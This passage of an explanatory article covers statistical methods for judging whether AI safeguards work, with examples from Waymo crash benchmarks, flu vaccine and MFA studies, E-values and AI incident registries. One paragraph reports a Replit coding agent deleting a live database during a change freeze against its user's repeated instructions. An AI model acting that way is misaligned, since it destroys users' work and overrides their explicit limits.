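Earlier cases are sometimes clearly an adequate control group. In infantile-onset Pompe disease, a rare inherited disorder, the heart and muscles fail within months. Of 61 untreated infants in earlier records, one lived to 18 months. All 18 infants in a trial of the enzyme alglucosidase alfa reached that age, though three needed a ventilator. It is hard to imagine a change in diagnosis or nursing that would explain such a large difference. Historical comparisons can also suggest what to test. *The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials on Health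 Policy and Medical Practice* (Gelband, 1983) reports that old clinic records suggested that removing only the tumour might be enough in breast cancer, and that a randomised trial then confirmed it.

The statistician Stuart Pocock set out conditions in 1976 for adding historical controls to a randomised control group:

- The earlier group received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that the current controls receive.
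- It came from a recent study with the same rules on who could take part.
- The researchers assessed outcomes in the same way.
- Important patient characteristics were similarly distributed.
- The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
- Nothing else suggests that the two control groups would have different results.

These conditions are demanding, and even similar trials can disagree. Pocock later looked at 19 cases in which a cancer research group had used the same treatment in two consecutive trials. The change in the death rate between trials ranged from a fall of 46% to a rise of 24%. Some of that variation was chance, but four of the 19 differences were significant at the 2% level, when chance alone would be expected to produce none or one. For an AI safeguard, replacing the underlying model between the two periods would violate the first condition.

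### Counting old data for less

An analyst doesn't have to choose between discarding old data and treating them as current. The power prior, introduced by Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen, gives them partial weight by raising their likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior for the current control rate ∝ initial prior × (likelihood of the old data)^a

The old data are ignored when a = 0 and count in full when a = 1. For a simple count, 200 old incidents with a = 0.1 have the weight of 20 current ones. Choosing a is difficult and largely a matter of judgement, because one old data set contains almost no information about how much conditions have changed since.

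A meta-analytic predictive prior instead estimates how much rates usually vary between periods. It treats each period's log rate as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The analyst estimates the distribution from several earlier periods and predicts what the current rate would have been without the measure. If k earlier periods each contain so many events that chance within them is negligible, the variance of the prediction is

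τ² + τ²/k

More periods shrink the second term, but not the first, which represents the current period's own departure from the average. Suppose τ is 0.3 and that the protected group is also so large that its rate is known exactly. A completely useless measure would then still produce rate ratios across these ranges:

| Earlier periods, each with unlimited data | 95% range of the rate ratio | Equivalent number of incidents in a current control group |
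|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 to 2.30 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.53 to 1.90 | 9 |
| Unlimited | 0.56 to 1.80 | 11 |

The log of a rate based on n independent events has a variance of about 1/n, which gives the last column. With τ = 0.3, even an unlimited archive provides no more precision than a current control group with 11 incidents. Halving τ to 0.15 narrows the last range to 0.75 to 1.34, which could still hide a 25% reduction.

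Suppose the invented company launches a second batch of 100 deployments, all protected from the first day. Its historical control is the original 100, which logged 200 incidents in their first half-year. With τ = 0.3, those 200 incidents count as about five current ones, a weight below 3%. Ten times as many old incidents would still count as fewer than six, so fixing a at 0.1 would give a large archive far too much influence. The company would also need several comparable earlier periods to estimate τ.

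Heinz Schmidli and colleagues developed a robust version of the predictive prior that mixes in a very vague prior, so the old data get less weight if current controls differ from them. But this only works when there are some current controls. If every new deployment has the safeguard, no statistical method can separate the safeguard's effect from drift using the counts alone.

### What the US drug regulator accepts

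In February 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on externally controlled trials, in which the control group comes from outside the trial, either from an earlier period or from another place during the same period. The FDA does not rule out such trials, but warns that in many situations they are unlikely to show credibly that a drug works. It considers them more suitable when doctors know the untreated course of the disease well and expect a large effect, but does not consider the rarity of a disease enough to justify them.

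Under the guidance, companies should choose the control group and the analysis before the trial starts, and discuss both with the agency early. They should also start follow-up at a comparable point in both groups. If patients join a trial six months after diagnosis and an analyst measures everyone's survival from diagnosis, the trial patients must have survived the first six months, but the controls may not have. A safeguard comparison has the same problem if a company counts only deployments that lasted long enough to receive the safeguard.

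### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented AI system that analysts compare with an external human control group. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with these crash rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
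| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes. The company doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a useful comparison.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense parts of a city usually have more crashes. The result depends heavily on San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. The San Francisco area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury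 crashes would still be about 76%.

Waymo also has to use the same units for both crash rates. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's own record counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the national rate of crashes makes an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

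Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal government. For injury crashes, Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported and divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, though some of those go unreported too, so it probably understates its reductions in those categories.

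The benchmark may also be out of date. The national figures that Waymo quotes from the study behind its benchmarks are for 2022. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, so nearly four-fifths of Waymo's current total mileage came later. If human injury crashes have become 15% rarer since the benchmark years, the estimated 82% reduction in injury crashes should be 79%. Even with between-period variation of τ = 0.3, the injury rate ratio of 0.18 would only widen to a range of about 0.10 to 0.32.

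### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers in the same places and years, 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's 82%, so an outdated benchmark is unlikely to have produced most of the result.

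Companies had to report incidents as small as a scraped undercarriage, so the study's researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 incidents. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance.

In the independent preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tested similar judgements with a language model and classed 26.8% of crashes as certainly or possibly reportable. If the same proportional increase applied to Waymo's 64, the 68% reduction would become about 60%. Jang also found reason for caution about the crash descriptions, which the operators write. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed the automated car striking the other party, but the model classified only seven that way from the descriptions.

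In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both figures could be right, because they cover different years and IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. But the difference hasn't been fully explained, and it is large enough that Waymo's 90% shouldn't be quoted as a reduction in crashes generally.

Another objection is that a driverless car on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of all driverless cases, 44% of those with a passenger in the automated car, and 66% of human cases. Leaving out the empty cars removes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human cases.

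Applying Jang's shares crudely to Waymo's injury figures would lower the 82% reduction to about 72%. Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of the benefit, but makes the good point that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%. Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question, because having nobody in the car prevents injuries but isn't evidence of better driving.

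The pattern across crash types also supports a real effect. Waymo reports 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes and 96% fewer in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. A benchmark that was simply too high would produce the same percentage reduction in all three. Waymo can do less about drivers who run into its cars, which would explain the smaller reduction in front-to-rear collisions. Using crash records from several operators, Jang found that automated cars hit another vehicle from behind only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common among human drivers.

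One objection to Waymo's control group is that it includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the 82% figure does not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on the status quo and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. The age of the human-driven cars seems to matter less. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not an independent check.

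Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and it publishes the identifiers so others can check its counts. Selectively reporting the crashes that matter most here would be risky for Waymo, and it would have to leave out a great many to produce an 82% reduction.

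These results cannbe applied to other driverless cars. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate their crash rates because only Waymo had supplied its mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier comparison with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, used mileage for both Waymo and Cruise from a state regulator. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, but the data covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

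## Comparing protected and unprotected cases when adoption was a choice

Using an unprotected group from the same period avoids the drift that affects historical controls, but the reasons some cases were protected and others were not can make the measure look more or less effective than it was.

Careful people tend to adopt protective measures early, which makes the measures look more effective than they are. Security Decision Science's *Measuring Control Effectiveness*, an online tutorial, simulates this with 200 organisations. The better-run ones have fewer incidents even without the software and are more likely to install it to monitor their computers for signs of attack. The software is set to prevent 30% of incidents, but the organisations that have it record 55% fewer than those without it.

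People also adopt protection because they are in danger. As the tutorial notes, the most-attacked part of a network will still have more incidents with a firewall than a quiet part has without one. The invented company likewise protected its ten worst deployments. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment (the indication) also predicts the outcome.

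Both patterns can occur in the same data. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, point out that companies may test their most automated AI systems more rigorously, which would make automation look safer than it is. Those systems may also handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases, which would make automation look more dangerous than it is. An analyst who doesn't know which pattern is stronger can't tell in which direction a simple comparison is biased.

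### Fewer deaths before the flu arrived

Studies of influenza vaccination in older people are the best-known example of careful adopters. Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. They compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people during the influenza season, as earlier studies had done, but also before and after it:

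| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated | Risk of hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die when there was little or no influenza for the vaccine to prevent. They must have been healthier to begin with, probably because people who are close to death or too frail to go out are less likely to get vaccinated in the autumn. That would also explain why the gap narrowed, since many of the frailest unvaccinated people would have died in the first few months.

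Deaths before the season are a negative control, an outcome that the measure can't affect but the suspected confounder can. Dividing the ratio during the season by the one before it overcorrects, because the bias had already weakened by the season. The result, 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, would mean that the vaccine killed people. If the bias during the season was midway between its values before and after (0.54 for deaths, 0.83 for admissions), the corrected ratios are 1.04 and 0.99. The midpoint is only a guess, and its error could easily hide a small real benefit. Jackson and colleagues concluded only that the bias was large enough to account for the whole association.

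The size of the reported benefit is another reason for doubt. According to *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*, many studies reported that vaccination halved the risk of dying from any cause in winter. But influenza causes only about 5% of winter deaths, so even a perfect vaccine could prevent no more than about 5% of them.

The vaccine may still be useful. *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations* cites a randomised trial in people aged 60 and over, in which the vaccine prevented 58% of confirmed influenza cases with symptoms. If it also prevented 58% of influenza deaths, winter deaths from all causes would fall by about 3%. That reduction would be well worth having but too small to detect next to a bias of this size.

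Some researchers disputed that bias caused the differences outside the influenza season. The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reports two of their arguments. One was that vaccination is common among frail patients, so a frail unvaccinated minority is unlikely to explain the differences. The other was that some influenza circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine may prevent deaths then too. If that were the main reason for the differences, the apparent benefit should be smaller before the season than during it, but Jackson and colleagues found it was larger.

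The review also describes a study that used an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets vaccinated but has no other connection with the outcome. A conventional analysis of the same database had found an apparent benefit outside the season, but the instrumental variable analysis eliminated it. This is good evidence for the bias if the instrument really had no other connection with deaths.

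### Accounts with and without a second login step

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code on the user's phone. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated its effect on business accounts. All six authors worked at Microsoft, whose login service they studied.

The researchers began with accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists had reviewed a sample of the logs to decide whether an attacker had got in. To estimate the total number of compromised accounts, the researchers used the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists apply to events that people under-report. This method is the same as the correction for the recording share. It divides the number of confirmed cases by the share of all cases that the review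 caught.

| | Confirmed compromises | Estimated share caught | Estimated total | Share of accounts compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 2.20–3.01% | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 0.18–0.26% | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The rate ratio is 0.0079/1.0071 = 0.0078, a reduction of 99.22%. Meyer and colleagues also stress that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99% of accounts without MFA also stayed secure.

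The estimated reduction depends heavily on the correction. The published percentages imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so the confirmed cases alone would give a reduction of about 91%. The rest of the reduction comes from the estimate that the review was 12 times as likely to catch a compromise if the account had MFA. Meyer and colleagues say they used random samples of all accounts to estimate the share of compromises caught in each group, but they don't give the sample sizes. At a rate of 0.0079%, a random sample of a million accounts with MFA would contain only about 79 compromised accounts, so it is unclear how they could have estimated the share caught so precisely.

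The study also did not adjust for differences between users with and without MFA. The administrator at a user's organisation decides which resources require it. Administrators who require MFA may also train their staff better and remove old accounts sooner, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. They may also require it because their organisation holds data that attackers want, which would make it look less effective than it is.

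Even strong confounding would leave a large effect. If accounts with MFA would have been five times less likely to be compromised even without it, the reduction in risk from MFA would be 96% instead of 99.22%. The study is good evidence that MFA prevents most compromises, but the digits after the decimal point mean very little.

A second part of the study doesn't depend on who adopted MFA. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the researchers found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had tried to enter with the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. This part of the study had no unprotected group and hardly needed one, because an attacker with the right password would usually have got into an account that asked for nothing else. When analysts know how an attack works, they can sometimes work out the counterfactual without a control group. The 98.6% applies only to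 attacks with leaked passwords, and only to those that the reviewers could recognise.

In the same sample, codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's own app in just under 1%. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, but that figure compares failure rates. Text messages stopped 98.3% of attacks and the app 99.0%, and some of that gap may again reflect which organisations chose which method.

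### Adjusting for risk

If an analyst knows what made the two groups different, some of the distortion can be removed. Suppose that the invented company now lets customers decide for each session whether to switch the safeguard on. It later compares 10,000 protected sessions with 10,000 unprotected ones. In low-risk sessions the agent only reads files, and in high-risk sessions it can also send money. These figures are invented too:

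| | Protected sessions | Incidents | Unprotected sessions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 8,000 | 8 (0.1%) | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) |
| High-risk | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 8,000 | 80 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 28 (0.28%) | 10,000 | 82 (0.82%) |

Overall, incidents are 66% rarer in protected sessions, but within each risk group the reduction is zero. The safeguard did nothing, and the overall difference arose because customers used it mostly in low-risk sessions. If they had instead used it for 8,000 high-risk and 2,000 low-risk sessions, even a safeguard that prevented half of all incidents would have looked harmful, with 41 incidents in protected sessions and 28 in unprotected ones, an apparent rise of 46%.

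Comparing protected and unprotected sessions within each risk group is called stratification. To get one overall figure, the analyst gives both sides the same mix of risk groups. If each risk group makes up half of the sessions, the protected and unprotected rates are both 0.55%, so the rate ratio is 1. The method becomes impractical with many characteristics, because ten yes-or-no characteristics already create 1,024 groups, many of them empty.

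Groups that are too broad also leave some confounding behind. When Security Decision Science compared organisations within four bands of quality, the apparent reduction fell only from 55% to 43%. The better-run organisations in each band were still more likely to have the software. (The simulation's code also rounds fractions of an incident down, so the software really prevents about 38% of incidents instead of the stated 30%. The remaining error is smaller than the tutorial's own figures suggest.)

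Matching pairs each protected case with a similar unprotected one and drops the cases without a partner. In the example, this produces only 2,000 low-risk pairs and 2,000 high-risk pairs. Each side of the matched sample has 22 incidents, so the estimated effect is zero. This is correct, but the estimate leaves out 12,000 of the 20,000 sessions. If the safeguard worked better in high-risk sessions, the matched estimate would also differ from the average effect among the protected sessions, most of which were low-risk.

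Instead of matching on each characteristic, an analyst can combine them in a propensity score, the probability that a case with given characteristics gets the protection. Here the score is 0.8 for low-risk sessions and 0.2 for high-risk ones. Weighting divides each protected case by its score and each unprotected case by one minus its score, so that each group stands in for all 20,000 sessions:

protected: 8/0.8 + 20/0.2 = 110 incidents

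unprotected: 2/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 110 incidents

The rate ratio is again 1. Weighting becomes unstable when some scores are close to 0 or 1. A protected session that had a 1% chance of protection counts as 100 sessions, so a single incident in it could determine the result.

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts harm from the same characteristics. The estimated number of incidents if every session had the safeguard is

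sum of predictions for all sessions + sum over protected sessions of (actual − predicted incidents) ÷ propensity score

An analyst does the same for the unprotected side, using one minus the score. The method gets its name because, in large samples, the answer is right if either model is right. Suppose the harm model ignores risk and predicts a rate of 0.28% for every session with the safeguard, or 56 incidents in total. Among the protected sessions, it predicts 14.4 too many incidents for low-risk sessions and 14.4 too few for high-risk ones. Dividing these errors by the propensity scores of 0.8 and 0.2 gives corrections of −18 and +72, which raise the total from 56 to the correct 110. If the harm model were correct, the errors would be zero, so a wrong propensity score would not affect the answer. If both models ignored risk, the method would give 56 incidents against 164, which is the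 same false reduction of 66% as before.

### When adjustment makes things worse

All of these methods assume that, among cases with the same measured characteristics, nothing else that affects harm also affects who gets the protection. They also need some protected and some unprotected cases of every kind. If no customer ever switched the safeguard off for a large payment, any estimate of its effect on large payments would be extrapolated from smaller ones. And the characteristics must be measured accurately, because adjusting for a poor measure of risk removes only part of the difference in risk between the two groups.

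The first assumption failed badly in the influenza studies. When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for diagnoses in medical records, the apparent benefit of vaccination grew in every period, including before the influenza season. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same among about 140,000 people in Manitoba. The researchers adjusted for age, income, illnesses, doctor visits and earlier vaccinations, and also tried propensity scores. These adjustments consistently raised the estimates, which were higher before the season than during it.

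A likely explanation is that both patterns of adoption were present. Doctors urge people with chronic illnesses to get vaccinated, so vaccinated people have more recorded diagnoses, and adjusting for those diagnoses corrects for that. But the records don't show how frail people are, so the bias from healthier people choosing vaccination remains. The two biases had partly cancelled out until the adjustment removed one of them.

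An adjustment should exclude anything that the measure itself changes, even when that information is available. If the safeguard works by stopping the agent from taking risky steps, then comparing protected and unprotected sessions with the same number of risky steps hides the benefit.

A less obvious mistake is to analyse only detected incidents, which Security Decision Science warns against because detection depends on both the software and the incidents. Suppose that protected and unprotected sessions each have 100 incidents, 20 of them severe. The safeguard prevents no incidents, but it detects all 100 in the protected sessions. Without it, the company notices all 20 severe incidents but only 20 of the 80 mild ones. Half of the detected incidents in unprotected sessions are therefore severe, compared with a fifth in protected sessions, so the safeguard seems to make incidents milder.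 Detection is what statisticians call a collider, a variable that two other variables both influence.

It is usually safer to adjust only for characteristics that were already settled before anyone chose the protection. Some of these may affect who adopts the measure but have no other link to harm, such as which sales office a customer dealt with. Adjusting for them makes the estimate less precise and can amplify any remaining confounding.

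### When the clock starts

Timing can create a difference even between identical cases. Suppose that the invented company closes any deployment that has a catastrophic failure, that these failures occur once per ten deployment-years on average, and that 100 deployments add a useless safeguard after running for six months. None of them failed in those six months, because a deployment that failed would have been closed before it could add the safeguard. About five of them fail in the next six months. An analyst who counts them as protected for the whole year gets about five failures in 100 deployment-years, half the true rate.

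This error is called immortal time bias because the protected group includes a period in which, by definition, its members could not die. The first six months should count as unprotected time, which gives the protected group its true rate of five failures in 50 deployment-years. Leaving those months out of the unprotected group's total would also make that group's failure rate look too high.

One way to avoid such mistakes is to emulate a target trial, an approach that the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins did much to popularise. The analyst first describes the randomised trial that would have answered the question, including who could take part, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and which outcome would be measured. The analyst then follows that plan as closely as existing records allow.

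On 1 March, the invented company would list all deployments running without the safeguard and compare those that switched it on that day with similar ones that didn't. It would count failures from 1 March in both groups and adjust only for what it knew before then. It could repeat this every month, so a deployment that adopts the safeguard in June would serve as a control from March to May.

The plan must also specify how to treat controls that adopt the safeguard later. Keeping them in their original group estimates the effect of switching it on in March, even though some controls switched it on soon afterwards. Ending their follow-up when they adopt it comes closer to comparing protection with no protection, but the analyst then needs weights to account for why they adopted it.

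An emulated trial still doesn't assign protection at random. It would have prevented the error with the first six months, but in the vaccine studies it would still have compared frail people with healthier ones. The company could use a negative control to look for such hidden differences. If the safeguard only blocks unauthorised payments, it shouldn't affect how often customers enter a wrong invoice address. If protected deployments also had 40% fewer wrong addresses, their staff would probably be more careful in general.

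A negative control is useful only if the same hidden differences affect it. Careful staff may make fewer typing errors, but counting those errors doesn't help an analyst tell which deployments attract attackers. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* also mentions positive controls, which test whether the method reproduces a known effect. These are harder to find because researchers rarely know the true size of an effect.

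### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst who can't measure a confounder can still calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe a confounder with two numbers. One is how many times more common it is in one group than in the other (a). The other is how many times higher the risk of harm is with it than without it (b). It can change a rate ratio by at most a factor of

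B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

In their example, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as infants who were exclusively breastfed. The study had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and quadrupled the risk of death, B would be 2 × 4/(2 + 4 − 1) = 1.6. Adjusting for smoking would still leave a ratio of at least 3.9/1.6 = 2.4, so under these assumptions smoking could not explain the whole result.

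The E-value summarises this in one number. It is the strength that both associations would need if they were equally strong. Setting a and b to the same value E, and B to the observed rate ratio RR, gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An analyst first inverts ratios below 1. The E-value for the breastfeeding study is about 7.2. The analyst can also apply the formula to the end of the confidence interval closest to 1, which gives 3.0 for this study. If the interval includes 1, its E-value is 1.

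The safeguard in the invented company's sessions had no effect, but the crude ratio of 28/82 inverts to 2.93, which gives an E-value of about 5.3. An analyst who thought that nothing about the sessions could be associated more than fivefold with both protection and harm might wrongly conclude that the safeguard works. High-risk sessions were four times as common in the unprotected group and ten times as likely to lead to an incident, so B = 4 × 10/(4 + 10 − 1) = 3.08. That is enough to explain the ratio of 2.93, even though one of the two associations is weaker than 5.3. The E-value is the minimum strength required only when both associations are equal. If one is 4, the other has to be at least 8.2.

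In the vaccine study, the ratio of 0.39 for deaths before the season, when the vaccine could do almost nothing, has an E-value of 4.6. The ratio of 0.56 for deaths during the season has an E-value of about 3.0. Hidden differences between the groups were therefore more than strong enough to produce the seasonal result, even though an E-value of 3.0 might have seemed reassuring on its own.

### How researchers use E-values

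Researchers often treat an E-value as reassurance. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Researchers concluded in only 14 of the papers that confounding was likely to threaten any of their main findings. The median E-value was 1.82 where they thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the E-values can hardly have determined their judgments. Only 19 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

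*Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, describes its data as "pseudo-randomized" after propensity weighting and takes high E-values as grounds for confidence that hidden confounding is not a major issue. Neither step is valid. Weighting balances only measured variables, and the E-value is only a transformation of the rate ratio, so it contains no information about which confounders exist. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* is more careful. It reports an E-value of 1.63 for its main estimate and 1.16 for the confidence limit, and says that the E-value is not evidence of causality.

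Supporters of the E-value reply that the usual alternative is worse. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, note that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. Kaufman (2020) similarly describes the standard practice as treating observational data as if they came from a randomised experiment, but thinks a sample this small can't support firm conclusions. Both have a point, but an E-value that researchers misread as showing that confounding isn't a problem could be worse than no discussion of it, since readers may stop looking for the confounder.

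VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers name the confounders they are worried about, compare the E-value with the strength of the characteristics they measured, and always report the E-value for the confidence interval. They also warn that even a large E-value offers little reassurance when several important confounders are missing, because their combined effect can be very large.

The E-value is more useful for testing a specific smaller reduction than for testing no effect. For Microsoft's 99.22% reduction, the E-value for no effect is about 250, and no plausible difference between organisations is that strong. A confounder would need associations of about 25 with both MFA and compromise to lower the reduction to 90%, but only about 4.5 to lower it to 98%. These numbers cover only confounding, not errors in the estimated share of compromises that the review caught.

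For the invented company's earlier difference-in-differences estimate of 0.83, the E-value is about 1.7, and the E-value for the interval is 1. The 1.7 also overstates how robust the estimate is. If only the managers of the ten got the stern email, its association with protection is as strong as it can be, and B is then the email's effect on incidents. An email that reduced incidents by 17% would explain the whole result.

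## What public AI incident records can show about safeguards

People outside the companies that run AI systems usually can't see how often those systems run, which of them have a safeguard or how often nothing goes wrong. Instead, they have public collections of reported incidents, which contain harmful events and some near misses but not the uneventful cases, with and without safeguards, that an analyst needs to calculate a rate.

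### How an event gets into a public record

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group reports of the same event into one incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of those who described their methods passed on articles they came across. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on what a small group of people happens to read.

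The OECD runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news platform groups articles about the same AI-related event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can be recorded as a second incident. It also includes some general stories about trends. When they searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 85 matches, of which four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

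*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is narrower and covers mainly AI agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and researchers' demonstrations. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a supporting quotation, and a second person checked them all. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

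Before any of these collections can include an event, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, write it down and disclose it. The report must then be picked up and judged to be within scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as six successive filters whose biases multiply. If each filter let through half of all events, 1.6% would reach the collection. If each let through 60% the following year, the number of recorded incidents would triple without any change in harm.

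The filters also let through some kinds of harm more often than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking customer is likely to be recorded, but the less visible harm from a credit model that penalises people in certain postcodes is not. A safeguard that prevented only shocking replies would therefore reduce the incident count by a much larger proportion than it reduced the total harm.

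### Why safeguards that hold rarely appear

Hardly anyone reports an attack that a safeguard stopped. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and that none of their counts estimates how common incidents are, how risky a vendor is or how well controls work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't mention how the controls performed.

If the press reports only successful attacks, protected agents can make up a growing share of recorded incidents just because more agents are protected. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on AI agents, half of them on agents with a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts. Attempts on the other agents always succeed. If the press reports every success, the record will contain 500 incidents without the safeguard and 50 with it, and the safeguard will have failed in all 50. If the safeguard later becomes so common that protected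 agents face 900 of the 1,000 attempts, the record will contain 100 incidents without it and 90 with it. Protected agents will then account for nearly half of all incidents, up from about 9%, although the safeguard still stops 90% of attempts.

An analyst who knew how many attempts each group faced could still recover the 90%, by comparing 90 successes in 900 attempts with 100 in 100. Epidemiologists use a similar approach, called the screening method, which compares the vaccinated share of patients with the vaccinated share of the population. It is subject to the same confounding as other comparisons with unprotected cases. Applying it to AI safeguards also requires knowing the share of attempts or sessions that had protection, which companies rarely publish.

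Some AI agents need a person's approval before they take a consequential step. Among the registry's records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, actual harm occurred in 2 of the 25 cases involving approval (8%), compared with 32 of the 59 involving fully autonomous agents (54%). A reader could easily mistake this comparison for evidence about approval as a safeguard.

Of the 25 approval records, 23 came from people who had reported a flaw or staged a demonstration, and such records almost never involve harm to anyone. With records of this kind excluded from both groups, harm occurred in both of the remaining approval cases and in 30 of the 33 remaining autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalogue to give both groups the same mix of record types, the shares involving harm were 41% and 45%, respectively. Human approval may well prevent a lot of harm, but the registry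 can't show it, because an approval step that stopped a bad action would seldom have produced a record.

The mix of sources affects the registry's other percentages too. One independent research site supplies 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding that site raises the share with actual harm from 24% to 31%.

Records of failures are more useful for deciding what to test. One incident is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The registry has 92 records of failures like this one, in which no attacker was involved, and 87 of them did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests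 for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker, so passing them all would not show whether a safeguard would have helped at Replit.

### Reporting laws will change the counts

Several new laws oblige companies to report AI incidents, and each may change the recording share on a known date. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare what the laws cover:

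| Law | Reportable events | Start |
|---|---|---|
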